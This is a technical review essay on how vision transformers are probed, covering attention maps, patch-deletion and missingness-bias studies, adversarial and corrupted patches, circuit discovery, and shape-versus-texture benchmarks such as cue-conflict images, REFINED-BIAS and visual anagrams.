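Suppose a ViT's class token attends mostly to the fur in a clear photograph of a tabby and mostly to the ears in a noisy one, and the label changes to "fox". For several reasons, this doesn't show that the ViT needed the fur to recognize the tabby.

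An attention weight alone doesn't determine how much a patch contributes, because the class token receives each patch's value vector multiplied by its weight. If a wall patch has a weight of 0.6 but its value vector would raise the cat score by only 0.1, it contributes 0.06. An ear patch with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector that would raise the score by 2 contributes 0.2, more than three times as much, although a map of the weights would show the wall as six times as important.

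The map also shows positions, not features. Strong attention to the cat's side could reflect the hairs, the stripes, the ginger colour or the outline of the back. In the later layers, even the position is uncertain. Ghiasi and colleagues' test of single patch tokens showed that a token that starts as part of an ear has by then received much information about the rest of the animal. Attention rollout, a common way of drawing maps, is meant to account for this mixing by combining the attention of all layers. But as *There is More to Attention* (2025) notes, it still assumes that the raw weights explain the answer. Critics of that assumption cite experiments by Jain and Wallace, who found that shuffling a model's attention weights often left its predictions unchanged.

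Noise changes the attention and the tokens at the same time, so a changed label can have several explanations. In a noisy image of a cat, the attention may have moved because the fur was no longer recognisable, or the fur may have been recognisable but lost its influence when the attention moved. False detail in the ear patches could also have changed the label, with the shift in attention making no difference. An experimenter could test whether the change in attention mattered by running the noisy image with the attention weights from the clean one, and the clean image with the weights from the noisy one. To test whether the fur itself mattered, the experimenter would have to alter only the fur.

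## What corrupting or removing single patches shows

It is hard to alter only the fur in a photograph of a cat, so experimenters alter patches, which is easier. They corrupt a chosen set of patches, blank them out or remove their tokens, then run the model again. If the score for "tabby" falls when the patches showing the ears change but barely moves when those showing the wall behind the cat change, the model probably used something in the ear patches.

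### A deletion test with two heat maps

A heat map gives each patch a number for its importance to the label. Some methods compute these numbers with attention rollout, and others use gradients, which measure how much the class score would change if a pixel changed slightly. A *deletion test* checks a heat map by removing patches from most to least important. If the map is right, the class score falls early. An *insertion test* starts from an empty image and adds the patches in the same order, so the score should rise early.

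Suppose the tabby photograph has only four regions: an ear, the flank, a paw and the wall. Heat map A ranks them in that order. Heat map B puts the wall first, then the flank, the paw and the ear. With invented scores for "tabby", a deletion test could go like this:

| Regions removed | Score, following map A | Score, following map B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.50 (ear) | 0.85 (wall) |
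| 2 | 0.20 (and flank) | 0.70 (and flank) |
| 3 | 0.10 (and paw) | 0.55 (and paw) |
| All 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The usual summary is the area under the curve of scores $s_0,\dots,s_4$:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{s_0}{2}+s_1+s_2+s_3+\frac{s_4}{2}\right)$$

Map A gets 0.32 and map B gets 0.64. Lower is better in a deletion test, so map A is the better guide to what this imaginary model relies on. In an insertion test, the scores might rise through 0.05, 0.55, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.90 for map A, and through 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.90 for map B. The areas would be 0.66 and 0.34. Higher is better in an insertion test, so map A would again be the better guide.

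Both tests assume that blanking a region affects the model only by removing information, but in real models it often has other effects too.

### Accuracy with most of the image blanked

In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) blanked random patches in ImageNet validation photographs. Their method, called PatchDrop, sets the pixels to zero rather than removing the patches, so the model still receives a token for each one.

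When Naseer and colleagues blanked half of the patches, DeiT-S still labelled 70% of the photographs correctly, while a ResNet-50 of about the same size got 0.1% right. The larger DeiT-B reached 37% with 90% of the patches blanked, leaving about 20 of 196. The ViTs also did better than the ResNet-50 when the blanked patches were mainly in the foreground or mainly in the background.

To see what happened inside the models, they correlated the final class token of each photograph with that of its blanked copy. For the ResNet-50, they used the features just before the class scores.

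| Model | 25% blanked | 50% blanked | 75% blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (CNN) | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| DeiT-B | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| ViT-L | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| T2T-24 (a ViT variant) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.31 |

The ViTs' class tokens clearly changed less than the ResNet's features. But the table doesn't give a baseline correlation for two unrelated photographs. If all of a model's class tokens share a large common component, their correlation will be fairly high whatever the images show.

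Naseer and colleagues also averaged DeiT-B's attention over the whole validation set, with the same patches blanked in every photograph. The early layers attended to all areas, while the deeper layers attended mostly to the visible patches. This average is better evidence than a few example maps, but it doesn't show what the model used in the visible patches.

The ResNet-50's 0.1% accuracy is suspiciously low. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would do as well, and half a photograph surely contains something useful. The black squares themselves probably caused most of the collapse, since the ResNet-50 that Hooker and colleagues retrained on damaged photographs did far better with even fewer pixels. However, they removed scattered pixels instead of whole squares.

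### Why a blank square is not neutral

Covering a patch with a black square adds edges to the image. On the pale wall, which has a brightness of 0.95, the square's border is more than nine times as strong as the edge in the earlier noise example, where brightness changed by 0.10. A grey square has weaker borders on a mid-grey background but strong ones on a white cat, and a square of random noise adds fine detail as well as borders. A photograph with dozens of such squares is also unlike anything in an ordinary training set.

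A CNN can't easily avoid this problem, because its filters slide over the whole grid and need a value at every position. But a ViT can omit patches altogether. The program computes the tokens as usual, then deletes the unwanted ones before the first attention layer. The remaining tokens keep their position vectors, so if the patch showing an ear is kept, the model still has the information that it was at the top left.

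Omitting patches also changes the attention weights. If a token spread its attention equally over all 197 tokens and 98 of them came from blank patches, those patches would receive almost half of it. After those 98 tokens are deleted, the softmax divides the full weight among the remaining 99.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) compared blanking patches with omitting them on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They removed 16 × 16-pixel patches in random order, from most to least salient, or from least to most salient. For a ResNet-50 they painted the patches black, and for a ViT-S they dropped the corresponding tokens. They trained both models with only random crops and horizontal flips, so the heavier augmentation that ViTs often receive can't explain the results.

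As black squares covered more of the image, the ResNet increasingly predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton". Its predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the image was black, its new predictions were mostly unrelated in meaning to the original ones. Most of the ViT's predictions stayed the same, and when one changed, the new label was usually related to the original. Jain and colleagues call this distortion *missingness bias*, in which the model responds to the marks that the removal leaves behind.

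The main comparison changes both the model and the method of removal, so Jain and colleagues also tested the ViT with black squares. It still showed much less bias than the ResNet, and dropping the tokens reduced the bias further. The ViT's lower bias with black squares may be partly because each square fills exactly one patch, so its borders fall between patches, whereas a ResNet's filters cross them.

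Replacing the patches with the average colour, a random colour or randomly coloured pixels gave the ResNet about the same bias as blacking them out. Blurring them reduced the bias, but a blurred region still contains information. Jain and colleagues could often guess a photograph's label after blurring the whole image.

A shorter sequence of tokens could be unfamiliar to a ViT too, so they retrained both models with half the patches missing. After that, the ResNet kept its original predictions far more often, while the ViT behaved much as before. This is the paper's best evidence that dropping tokens does little harm in itself. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) claims that discarding tokens causes no missingness bias at all, but an unchanged average isn't enough to establish that.

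### What the bias does to a deletion test

Suppose the imaginary model in the deletion test is as sensitive to black squares as the ResNet. The first square cuts its score from 0.90 to 0.30 wherever it falls, and the second cuts it to 0.05. Both heat maps then get an area of 0.22, so they look equally good, and better than map A did before, even though map B still ranks the wall first.

Jain and colleagues found almost exactly this with LIME, a common method for making heat maps. LIME switches off random combinations of patches (1,000 per image in this experiment) and fits a linear model that predicts the class score from the patches left on. A patch's importance is its weight in that model.

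Deletion tests on a ResNet and a ViT compared four heat maps for each model: one from the model itself, one from a copy trained with a different random start, one from the other architecture and one with random values. On the ResNet, deleting patches according to any of the four maps changed the answers at roughly the same rate. On the ViT, using the model's own map changed the answers fastest, followed by its copy's map, while using the random map or the ResNet's map had little effect. After the ResNet was retrained on images with missing patches, using its own map also changed its answers fastest.

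They also made LIME maps using eight different colours to replace removed patches. The patches ranked as most important for the ResNet depended so much on the colour that maps made with different colours agreed little more than random ones. The ViT's maps agreed perfectly, but only because its removed patches were dropped as tokens instead of being coloured in, so their agreement doesn't show that the maps were right.

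### Correcting the bias at the output

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, disagree that correcting missingness bias requires retraining or changing the model. They fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on medical images and blacked out patches. In one example, the ViT detected a brain tumour in the complete scan but classified it as healthy after they masked irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible.

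They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class $c$ on complete images, $P_c$, and on blanked ones, $P'_c$:

$$D=\sum_c P'_c\,\ln\frac{P'_c}{P_c}$$

If a model classifies complete scans as "tumour" and "healthy" equally often but classifies 80% of blanked scans as "healthy", $D$ is about 0.19. If the proportions don't change, $D$ is 0.

Their remedy, MCal, leaves the ViT unchanged and replaces its class scores $z$ with $Wz+b$. They fit $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction for an image with blanked patches matches the original prediction for the complete image. With two classes, $W$ and $b$ contain only six numbers in total. MCal reduced the bias substantially, and often matched or outperformed both retraining and a ViT modified to ignore the removed patches. It didn't reduce accuracy, and it improved LIME's maps of the brain scans.

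Sridhar and colleagues conclude, with good reason, that the bias is often superficial. If a linear step can recover "tumour" from the class scores, evidence of the tumour must have survived through the ViT. But $D$ is a weak measure, because a model that mislabelled 50 tumours as healthy and 50 healthy scans as tumours would leave the proportions unchanged and score 0. The correction might also work less well with many classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, $W$ and $b$ would need about a million numbers, and Sridhar and colleagues warn of overfitting in such cases.

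### Corrupting some patches and not others

Blanking a patch tests what a model does without it, while corrupting a patch tests whether false information there can interfere with the model's use of good information elsewhere in the image.

In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2022) paired each of two DeiT models with a ResNet of similar size and similar accuracy on clean images. They trained the ResNets with the same recipe and images as the DeiT models, which the 2021 comparisons had not done. The recipe came from DeiT, so it may still favour the ViTs.

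They chose 10,000 photographs that both models labelled correctly and applied each of the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions to random patches at severity 5. The fooling rate is the percentage of photographs that a model then got wrong. They also tested adversarial patches, whose pixels an attacker adjusts over up to 10,000 steps to make the correct label less likely.

| Model | 32 patches corrupted | 96 corrupted | 160 corrupted | All 196 corrupted | 1 adversarial patch | 2 adversarial patches |
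|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.7% | 18.2% | 43.4% | 49.8% | 30.6% | 59.3% |
| DeiT-small | 1.8% | 7.4% | 22.1% | 38.9% | 61.5% | 95.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 6.8% | 31.6% | 56.4% | 61.3% | 39.4% | 73.8% |
| DeiT-tiny | 6.4% | 14.6% | 35.8% | 55.9% | 63.3% | 95.8% |

The ResNet-50 made about two and a half times as many errors as DeiT-small when 96 patches were corrupted, but only 1.3 times as many when the whole image was corrupted. This would be expected if DeiT-small relies on clean patches when there are any, since a fully corrupted image has none.

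The seams between clean and corrupted patches could produce a similar pattern. They line up with the borders of the ViT's patches but cut through the middle of the ResNet's filters, and they disappear when the corruption covers the whole image. But the seams are probably not the whole explanation, because the ViTs kept their lead when Gu and colleagues corrupted larger squares, which have fewer seams for the same area.

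A single adversarial patch covering only 0.5% of the image fooled DeiT-small twice as often as ResNet-50. Its effect depends on how precisely its pattern lines up with the ViT's grid. When Gu and colleagues moved the finished patch by one pixel, it fooled DeiT-tiny about 2.5% of the time. When they moved it by 16 pixels, so that it exactly filled a neighbouring cell of the grid, it still worked about 29% of the time. Shifting an ordinary texture by one pixel would hardly change it, so the success of such patches is weak evidence about which features a ViT uses in normal photographs.

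### The evidence from attention

Gu and colleagues explain both results by attention. They argue that a ViT attends less to naturally corrupted patches and too much to adversarial ones. The evidence for the claim about adversarial patches is much stronger.

For natural corruption, Gu and colleagues show attention rollout maps in which DeiT-tiny attends less to corrupted patches on the main object. They decided against gradient maps because they found them too noisy. The rollout maps are examples rather than measurements, and rollout has the weaknesses described earlier. The claim that ViTs ignore corrupted patches is plausible and fits the fooling rates, but the maps alone don't establish it.

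An adversarially attacked patch contained 1.98% of the total gradient in DeiT-small and 0.42% in the ResNet-50, compared with about 0.5% if gradients were spread evenly across patches. The pixel with the largest gradient was inside the attacked patch 8.3% of the time in DeiT-small and 0.17% of the time in the ResNet-50. The attacked patch therefore has an unusual influence on DeiT-small, though most of the gradient lies elsewhere, and these gradients are not attention weights.

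Gu and colleagues found more persuasive evidence by changing the attention directly. They divided the scores in the softmax by a temperature $T$ slightly above 1, which flattens the weights. If one token had a score of 8 and the other 196 had a score of 0, that token would receive 94% of the attention at $T=1$ and 71% at $T=1.3$. The flatter attention made both DeiT models harder to fool and seldom reduced their accuracy on clean images. MLP-Mixer, which also splits images into patches but has no attention, had a fooling rate of 31.36%, about the same as a ResNet.

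Adversarial patches seem to exploit something like token overfocusing, in which most tokens attend to the same few places. Natural noise may not do the same, because nobody optimises it to attract attention.

### How faithful the heat maps are

A heat map is *faithful* if it reflects what the model used. Deletion and insertion tests are the standard check, but they often rank different heat-map methods as best.

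*There is More to Attention* compared seven methods on several image collections. On SALICON, which contains scenes with several objects, all seven had insertion scores between 0.515 and 0.518, so the test barely distinguished them. On MexCulture, a collection of Mexican buildings, the scores ranged from 0.552 to 0.878. AttnLRP, which traces the class score back through the layers, had the lowest insertion score there but the best deletion score on SALICON.

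The paper also compares removing the most important patches first with removing the least important first. A large difference between the two suggests a good map. On ImageNet, random maps scored 0.02 and AttnLRP scored 8.69. A map that always marks the centre of the image scored 1.26, close to the 1.31 of the weakest real method, although it uses no information from the model. Photographers tend to put the object in the middle, so a map can do better than chance without explaining anything about the model.

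In 2024, Hu and colleagues proposed "faithful ViTs", which aim to keep both the label and the heat map stable when an attacker makes small changes to the image. The method adds Gaussian noise to the image, removes it with a diffusion model (a network trained to turn noise into images) and passes the result to an ordinary ViT. The noise has a standard deviation of 8/255, or about 0.03, well below severity 1 of ImageNet-C.

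Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, tried to reproduce the results. They removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels from 4,000 ImageNet photographs, in both orders, and confirmed the general trends and the ranking of the methods. They also tested how well the maps picked out the object during an attack. The proposed method raised pixel accuracy from 0.73 to 0.77, close to the original rise from 0.73 to 0.76, but on another measure of overlap with the object, one older method scored 0.42, compared with 0.58 in the original paper. Kurek and colleagues had to work from an outdated and incomplete version of the code, which may explain some of the differences. The processing took more than ten times as long in some cases.

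Kurek and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the word "faithful". Hu and colleagues' definition requires the most important patches and the predicted label to change little when the image changes a little. Kurek and colleagues point out that this describes stability, and they would rather call the result a robust ViT. A map that always marks the centre of the image would be perfectly stable, and it would often overlap with the object too. Kurek and colleagues also found a counterexample to one of the theorems as stated and had to revise the theorem.

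### Removing the object and tracing the connections

A heat map shows where in the image the evidence is, but not how it reaches the label. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) looked for the connections inside a ViT that carry the evidence for one class. Their method, Vi-CD, needs two versions of each photograph. The original contains an object, such as a zebra. In the altered version, a program has replaced the zebra with plausible background, which avoids the sharp borders of a blank square.

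They treat the ViT as a network of attention heads and MLPs, each of which passes its output to later parts. If $r_u(x)$ is the output of part $u$ for the original photograph and $r_u(\tilde x)$ its output for the photograph without the zebra, then a later part $v$ receives

$$\sum_{u}\left[i_{uv}\,r_u(x)+(1-i_{uv})\,r_u(\tilde x)\right]$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 for a connection that the experimenters keep and 0 for one that they replace. They go through the connections one at a time and replace each one with its zebra-free version. If the score for "zebra" hardly suffers, the replacement stays. The connections that remain at the end form the *circuit* for that class.

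In a ViT-B, fewer than 10% of the connections were enough for nearly perfect accuracy on the chosen class. The best earlier method needed about ten times as many for comparable accuracy. Related classes had similar circuits. For example, the circuits for two breeds of corgi shared more connections with each other than with the circuit for a revolver.

The circuit for a class isn't unique, because Żukowska and colleagues found somewhat different circuits when they used different photographs of the same class. They measured the overlap between circuits by dividing the number of shared connections by the number that appear in either circuit, and got 0.6 to 0.8. Two circuits of 100 connections each have an overlap of 0.6 if they share 75. The researchers interpret the difference as redundancy in the model, which may have several routes for the same evidence. The main accuracy figures cover only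 photographs of the chosen class, so they don't show whether the zebra circuit would misclassify a horse as a zebra.

Żukowska and colleagues tested whether such circuits affect CLIP's behaviour. Large words pasted onto photographs misled the model 39.1% of the time. Suppressing the words' influence in the circuits that carried it reduced this to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean photographs fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Random circuits of the same size did not give this result. This is much stronger evidence of a causal role than a heat map, because the experiment changes the model's internal activity and measures the outcome.

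### Edges and textures in the same patch

Removing the zebra removes its outline, stripes and colours together, so the circuit carries whatever mixture of these the ViT uses, and the procedure does not separate them. Removing a single patch, like an attention map, does not separate shape, texture and colour either, because even the tip of the tabby's ear contains a sharp boundary, fur and ginger colouring.

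Removing a few patches at a time may also underestimate how much a model relies on texture. If fur fills 60 patches, removing one leaves 59 with much the same information. The tip of the ear may occupy only one patch, so removing that patch removes that piece of shape. A model that depends mostly on fur could therefore be affected more by losing the ear patch than by losing a fur patch.

A ViT's high accuracy on photographs with large parts blanked out doesn't show that it recognises shapes. When half of a tabby is hidden, its fur is still visible, but its outline may be hard to recognise. Naseer and colleagues acknowledge that a model relying only on texture could still do well when part of an object's structure is missing.

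Patch tests can show where in an image the evidence for a label lies, and in a ViT, dropping tokens makes this possible without adding many false edges. To find out whether the evidence was an edge or a texture, an experimenter has to change one and keep the other within the same patch, for example by smoothing the fur inside an intact outline or by replacing a cat's fur with elephant skin.

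## Tests that set shape against texture

Cue-conflict images set shape against texture, which removing patches can't do. If the image shows a cat with elephant skin, for example, the experimenter records whether a model answers "cat" or "elephant". Researchers have used these images for years to compare ViTs with CNNs and people, but the images and the usual score both have faults. Newer tests correct some of these faults, and their results suggest that a ViT's training matters more than its architecture.

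### Cue-conflict images and the shape-bias score

Geirhos and colleagues made their images with style transfer, which uses a CNN to merge two pictures. A photograph of a cat supplies the content, and a close-up of elephant skin supplies the style. The program adjusts the pixels of a new image until the CNN's responses to it have the layout of the cat photograph and the statistics of the skin. If $F_{ip}$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $p$, those statistics are

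$$G_{ij}=\sum_p F_{ip}F_{jp}$$

Each entry of this table, known as a Gram matrix, measures how strongly two filters respond in the same places. The entry is a sum over all positions, so moving a pattern to another part of the picture hardly changes the matrix. $G$ is therefore a reasonable description of texture. But a filter in a deeper layer can respond to something as large as a numeral on a clock face, so the matrix for a picture of clocks also preserves some shape.

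The test covers 16 broad categories, such as cat, clock and boat, with ten shape photographs and three textures for each. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 of the 7,680 possible combinations. They used only source pictures that all four networks in their study had labelled correctly, so a wrong answer on a combined image couldn't be due to a network's failure to recognise one of its sources. The analysis leaves out 80 images whose shape and texture come from the same category.

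A model gives one answer per image. If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, then

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reference values for shape bias as 96% for people and 22% for a standard ResNet-50.

The shape bias score excludes every image on which a model's answer matches neither the shape nor the texture, and there can be many of these. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022), a ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 21.4%, but its answer matched one of the two cues on only 65.8% of the images. It therefore matched the shape on about 14% of all images, the texture on 52%, and neither on 34%.

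*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* illustrates the problem with two imaginary models. One names the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2%, and the other names them on 80% and 20%:

$$\frac{8}{8+2}=\frac{80}{80+20}=0.8$$

Two models can both have a shape bias of 80% even if one of them can hardly recognise anything. A model's score can also rise because it has become worse at recognising textures, without getting better at shapes.

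### Early results for ViTs

The first comparisons favoured ViTs over CNNs. Gavrikov and colleagues cite Tuli and colleagues (2021) as finding that ViTs are more human-like than CNNs, and Naseer and colleagues as finding that they have a higher shape bias. CLIP training raised the shape bias of ViTs further, to about 60% for a ViT-L/14, but didn't raise that of CNNs. In 2023 Dehghani and colleagues scaled a ViT to 22 billion parameters, and later papers cite that model, ViT-22B, as further evidence that newer networks process shape more like people do.

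These results are now mostly of historical interest. They showed that the texture preference of a 2018 ResNet-50 wasn't universal among image models. But the early ViTs often differed from the CNNs in training as well as architecture, and a single ratio can't show whether a ViT was better at recognising shapes or worse at recognising textures.

### What else the hybrid images contain

In a cue-conflict image, the elephant skin fills the whole picture, while the cat's shape occupies only part of it. *Signal Strength and Noise* measured the effect of this difference in area by removing the texture outside the object and then shrinking the object. The last three columns of the table below are calculated from the paper's shape-bias scores and the share of images on which the ResNet-50 named either cue.

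| Images | Shape bias | Answers by shape | Answers by texture | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 14% | 52% | 34% |
| Texture outside the object removed | 66.3% | 44% | 22% | 34% |
| Object also resized to 50% | 87.7% | 50% | 7% | 43% |
| Object also resized to 25% | 89.1% | 38% | 5% | 57% |

The same network goes from a strong texture bias to a strong shape bias without retraining. The last two rows also show the ratio's weakness in real data. When the object shrinks from 50% to 25%, the shape bias rises slightly, but the network classifies 12% fewer of all the images by shape.

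In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) gradually faded the image background to white, and shape bias rose in every model they tested. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) found the same effect when they masked the backgrounds and tested 86 models, many of them ViTs. Masking raised shape bias about as much as training on stylised images did. A model's shape bias therefore depends partly on how much texture the test images contain.

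The two cues also overlap. Burgert and colleagues object that the texture cue carries colour and local shape, and *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict* tests this by comparing models' accuracy on each class in the hybrid images, in plain silhouettes and in edge drawings. If the hybrids conveyed overall shape, models should recognise the shape cue best for the classes they recognise easily in silhouette. Instead, accuracy on the shape cue mainly followed accuracy on edge drawings. A "shape" answer may therefore depend on a local contour, such as a cat's ear, rather than the outline of the whole animal.

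Accuracy on the texture cue also correlated with accuracy on the shape-only images, which the researchers interpret as shape leaking into the texture. That is plausible, and some of their examples show it clearly, but a correlation over 16 classes is weak evidence for it. Some classes may be easier for a model to recognize from either shape or texture.

The balance between shape and texture also varies from image to image. In one hybrid, an elephant texture hides the shape of a keyboard almost completely. Twenty-two people asked to name both cues in a sample of images got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. The human preference for shape may therefore come partly from textures that people couldn't identify.

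### The effect of restricting the labels

An ImageNet model chooses among 1,000 labels, but the cue-conflict test counts only answers in its own 16 categories. If a model ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second for a cat-shaped image, and "rabbit" isn't in the test, the model gets credit for "cat". *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict* reports that CNNs named the shape on 4% of images and the texture on 21% when all labels counted. When only the 16 categories counted, the figures were 20% and 30%.

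The restriction inflates accuracy, but it seems to have little effect on shape bias. Going by the averages, shape bias rises from 16% to 40%, but the paper's scores for individual CNNs barely change. The ResNet-50 goes from 19% to 22%, and only one of the 14 CNNs exceeds 30% after the restriction. The researchers must have calculated the averages on a different basis. The restriction is also defensible, because the human observers chose from the same short list.

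### REFINED-BIAS

The same researchers built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, which never puts shape and texture cues in one image. It has 6,000 source pictures in 20 classes. People recognise ten of the classes, such as clocks and hourglasses, mainly by shape, and the other ten, such as strawberries and brain coral, mainly by texture.

To make a shape image, a program isolates the object, blurs its interior to suppress the texture, and draws the remaining contours as white lines on black. To make a texture image, it crops squares of four sizes from inside the object and rearranges them, which removes the outline and the arrangement of parts. The researchers then inspected the images and discarded the poor ones.

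The score uses the rank $r_i$ of the correct label among all the model's labels:

$$\text{shape sensitivity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

If the correct label ranks first, second and hundredth on three shape images, shape sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.50. Texture sensitivity uses the same formula on texture images. Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two, but the separate values are more useful because they show how well a model recognises each cue.

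In the human study, 66 people correctly named 99% of the REFINED-BIAS shape images and 87% of the texture images. They also agreed with one another more than the people who saw the cue-conflict images did. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, REFINED-BIAS scored 0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures, compared with 0.73 and 0.29 for cue conflict.

This comparison somewhat favours REFINED-BIAS, because its participants had to name one cue in each image, while the cue-conflict participants had to name two competing cues. Many participants in both groups also came from the researchers' own laboratory and personal networks. Still, the 45-point gap in texture accuracy is too large to dismiss, and the clean images are clearly easier to recognise.

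### ViTs on REFINED-BIAS

The ViTs in the study did well on both cues. The last column of this table follows from the two sensitivities.

| Model | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 53% |
| Swin-B (attention within shifting windows) | 0.80 | 0.75 | 52% |
| CMT-B (attention and convolutions) | 0.89 | 0.62 | 59% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.56 | 0.57 | 50% |
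| ResNet-50, heavy augmentation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 55% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 0.43 | 0.50 | 46% |
| BagNet-9 (a CNN that sees only tiny regions) | 0.05 | 0.72 | 7% |

The ViT-B beats the standard ResNet-50 on both shape and texture, so it would be misleading to say it swapped one cue for the other. But the ViT's training images included blends of several pictures, and the standard ResNet's did not. A ResNet-50 trained with a similar kind of augmentation beats the ViT-B on both cues. The researchers sensibly compare models only within each family, and the table is not evidence that attention explains the ViT's advantage over the standard ResNet.

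Swin and CMT are more sensitive to shape than the plain ViTs, which the researchers attribute to how these designs build global information from local features. The ViTs from DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, a public version of CLIP, all relied more on shape than texture on REFINED-BIAS, whereas the cue-conflict test showed no clear preference for most of the OpenCLIP models.

The adversarially trained ResNet-50 shows why the separate sensitivities matter. Its shape bias on the cue-conflict images is about 74%, more than three times the standard network's, but it recognises shapes less well than the standard network does on REFINED-BIAS. Adversarial training may have made it follow shape when shape and texture conflict, or it may mainly have weakened its response to the style-transfer textures.

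REFINED-BIAS tests shape with clocks and texture with strawberries, so a preference of 50% doesn't mean that a model treats the two cues of any one object equally. Its shape images are also white lines on black, which look less like a photograph than a rearranged patch of strawberry does. This could lower the measured shape sensitivity of a model that uses shape well on photographs.

The researchers validate REFINED-BIAS partly by showing that training methods meant to encourage shape raise its measure of shape preference, but this assumes that those methods work as intended. With less distinctive classes, none of the four methods they expected to raise shape preference had a significant effect. The very low shape sensitivity of BagNet-9 is better evidence for the benchmark, since a network that processes only 9×9-pixel regions has no access to the outline of a whole object. Because REFINED-BIAS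 doesn't put shape and texture in conflict, it measures what a model can recognise from each cue alone, not which one it would follow if they conflicted.

### Visual anagrams

Doshi and colleagues kept the texture the same and changed only the arrangement of the pieces. Each of their visual anagrams is a set of 16 square pieces that forms, for example, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. The pieces look like black paint on a grey background.

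A diffusion model generated each pair by removing noise a little at a time. At every step, the model predicted the noise once for the pieces in wolf order and once for the pieces in elephant order. The program put the second prediction back into wolf order, added it to the first and removed the combined noise. The pieces gradually came to suit both animals.

The *configural shape score* is the share of pairs for which a model labels both pictures correctly:

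$$\mathrm{CSS}=\frac{\text{pairs with both labels correct}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

With nine possible animals, guessing would solve about 1 pair in 81. A model that used only the pieces and ignored their order would give both pictures the same label and solve none. Weakening a model's response to texture can by itself raise its shape bias, but not this score.

There are 72 pairs, so each published percentage corresponds to a whole number of solved pairs:

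| Model | Pre-training | CSS | Pairs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with text | 77.8% | 56 |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 (ViT) | Images with text | 77.8% | 56 |
| DINOv2-B/14 (ViT) | Images without labels | 61.1% | 44 |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled images | 23.6% | 17 |
| ResNet-50 | Labelled images | 16.7% | 12 |
| BagNet-33 | Labelled images | 5.5% | 4 |

SigLIP and the supervised ViT-B/16 are both ViTs with the same patch size and nearly the same ImageNet accuracy (75.0% and 76.4%), but they differ by 39 pairs. The supervised ViT and the ResNet-50 differ by five, which could easily be chance with so few pairs. On this test, the kind of training matters far more than the choice between attention and convolution.

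It is less certain that the leading models score well because they use global shape better. SigLIP and DINOv2 were trained on much larger and more varied collections than ImageNet, which probably included many more paintings. A supervised ViT might fail on a painted wolf because paintings are unfamiliar to it. Testing the models on ordinary paintings in the same style would help separate the two explanations.

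Across the 86 models, the configural score correlated with shape bias at 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Adversarial training and training that keeps only the most active units both raised shape bias considerably but hardly changed the configural score. The adversarial training result agrees with the one from REFINED-BIAS, although the two tests use quite different images and scores.

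Doshi and colleagues also compared the models' internal vectors for pairs of pictures. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, two pictures made of the same pieces had similar vectors even if they showed different animals. By the last layers, two wolves made of different pieces had more similar vectors than a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces. In the ResNet-50, sharing pieces affected similarity more than sharing an animal did in every layer.

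### Restricting attention in the anagram test

To find out how DINOv2 combines the pieces, Doshi and colleagues restricted its attention in one layer at a time. In one condition, each patch could attend only to patches within one or two steps of it, counting horizontally and vertically. In the other, it could attend only to patches further away. The class token could still attend to everything.

Restricting attention to nearby patches greatly reduced DINOv2's score, most of all in the middle layers, while restricting it to distant patches made little or no difference. The supervised ViT-B/16 depended less on distant patches. Doshi and colleagues conclude that long-range attention, mainly in the middle layers, allows a ViT to recognise an arrangement of parts.

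However, the two conditions remove very different numbers of patches. DINOv2 divides the picture into a 16 × 16 grid of patches, and a patch away from the border has only 13 within two steps, including itself. The "nearby" condition therefore removes about 95% of the patches and the "distant" condition about 5%. The larger effect could come from the number of patches removed as much as from their distance. A fairer control would let each patch attend to 13 patches chosen at random from the whole picture.

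"Long-range" also includes fairly short distances here. DINOv2's patches are 14 pixels wide and the puzzle pieces are 64, so a patch three steps away may still lie within the same piece. The experiment shows that DINOv2 needs information from beyond each patch's immediate neighbours to solve the anagrams, but it doesn't isolate communication between pieces.

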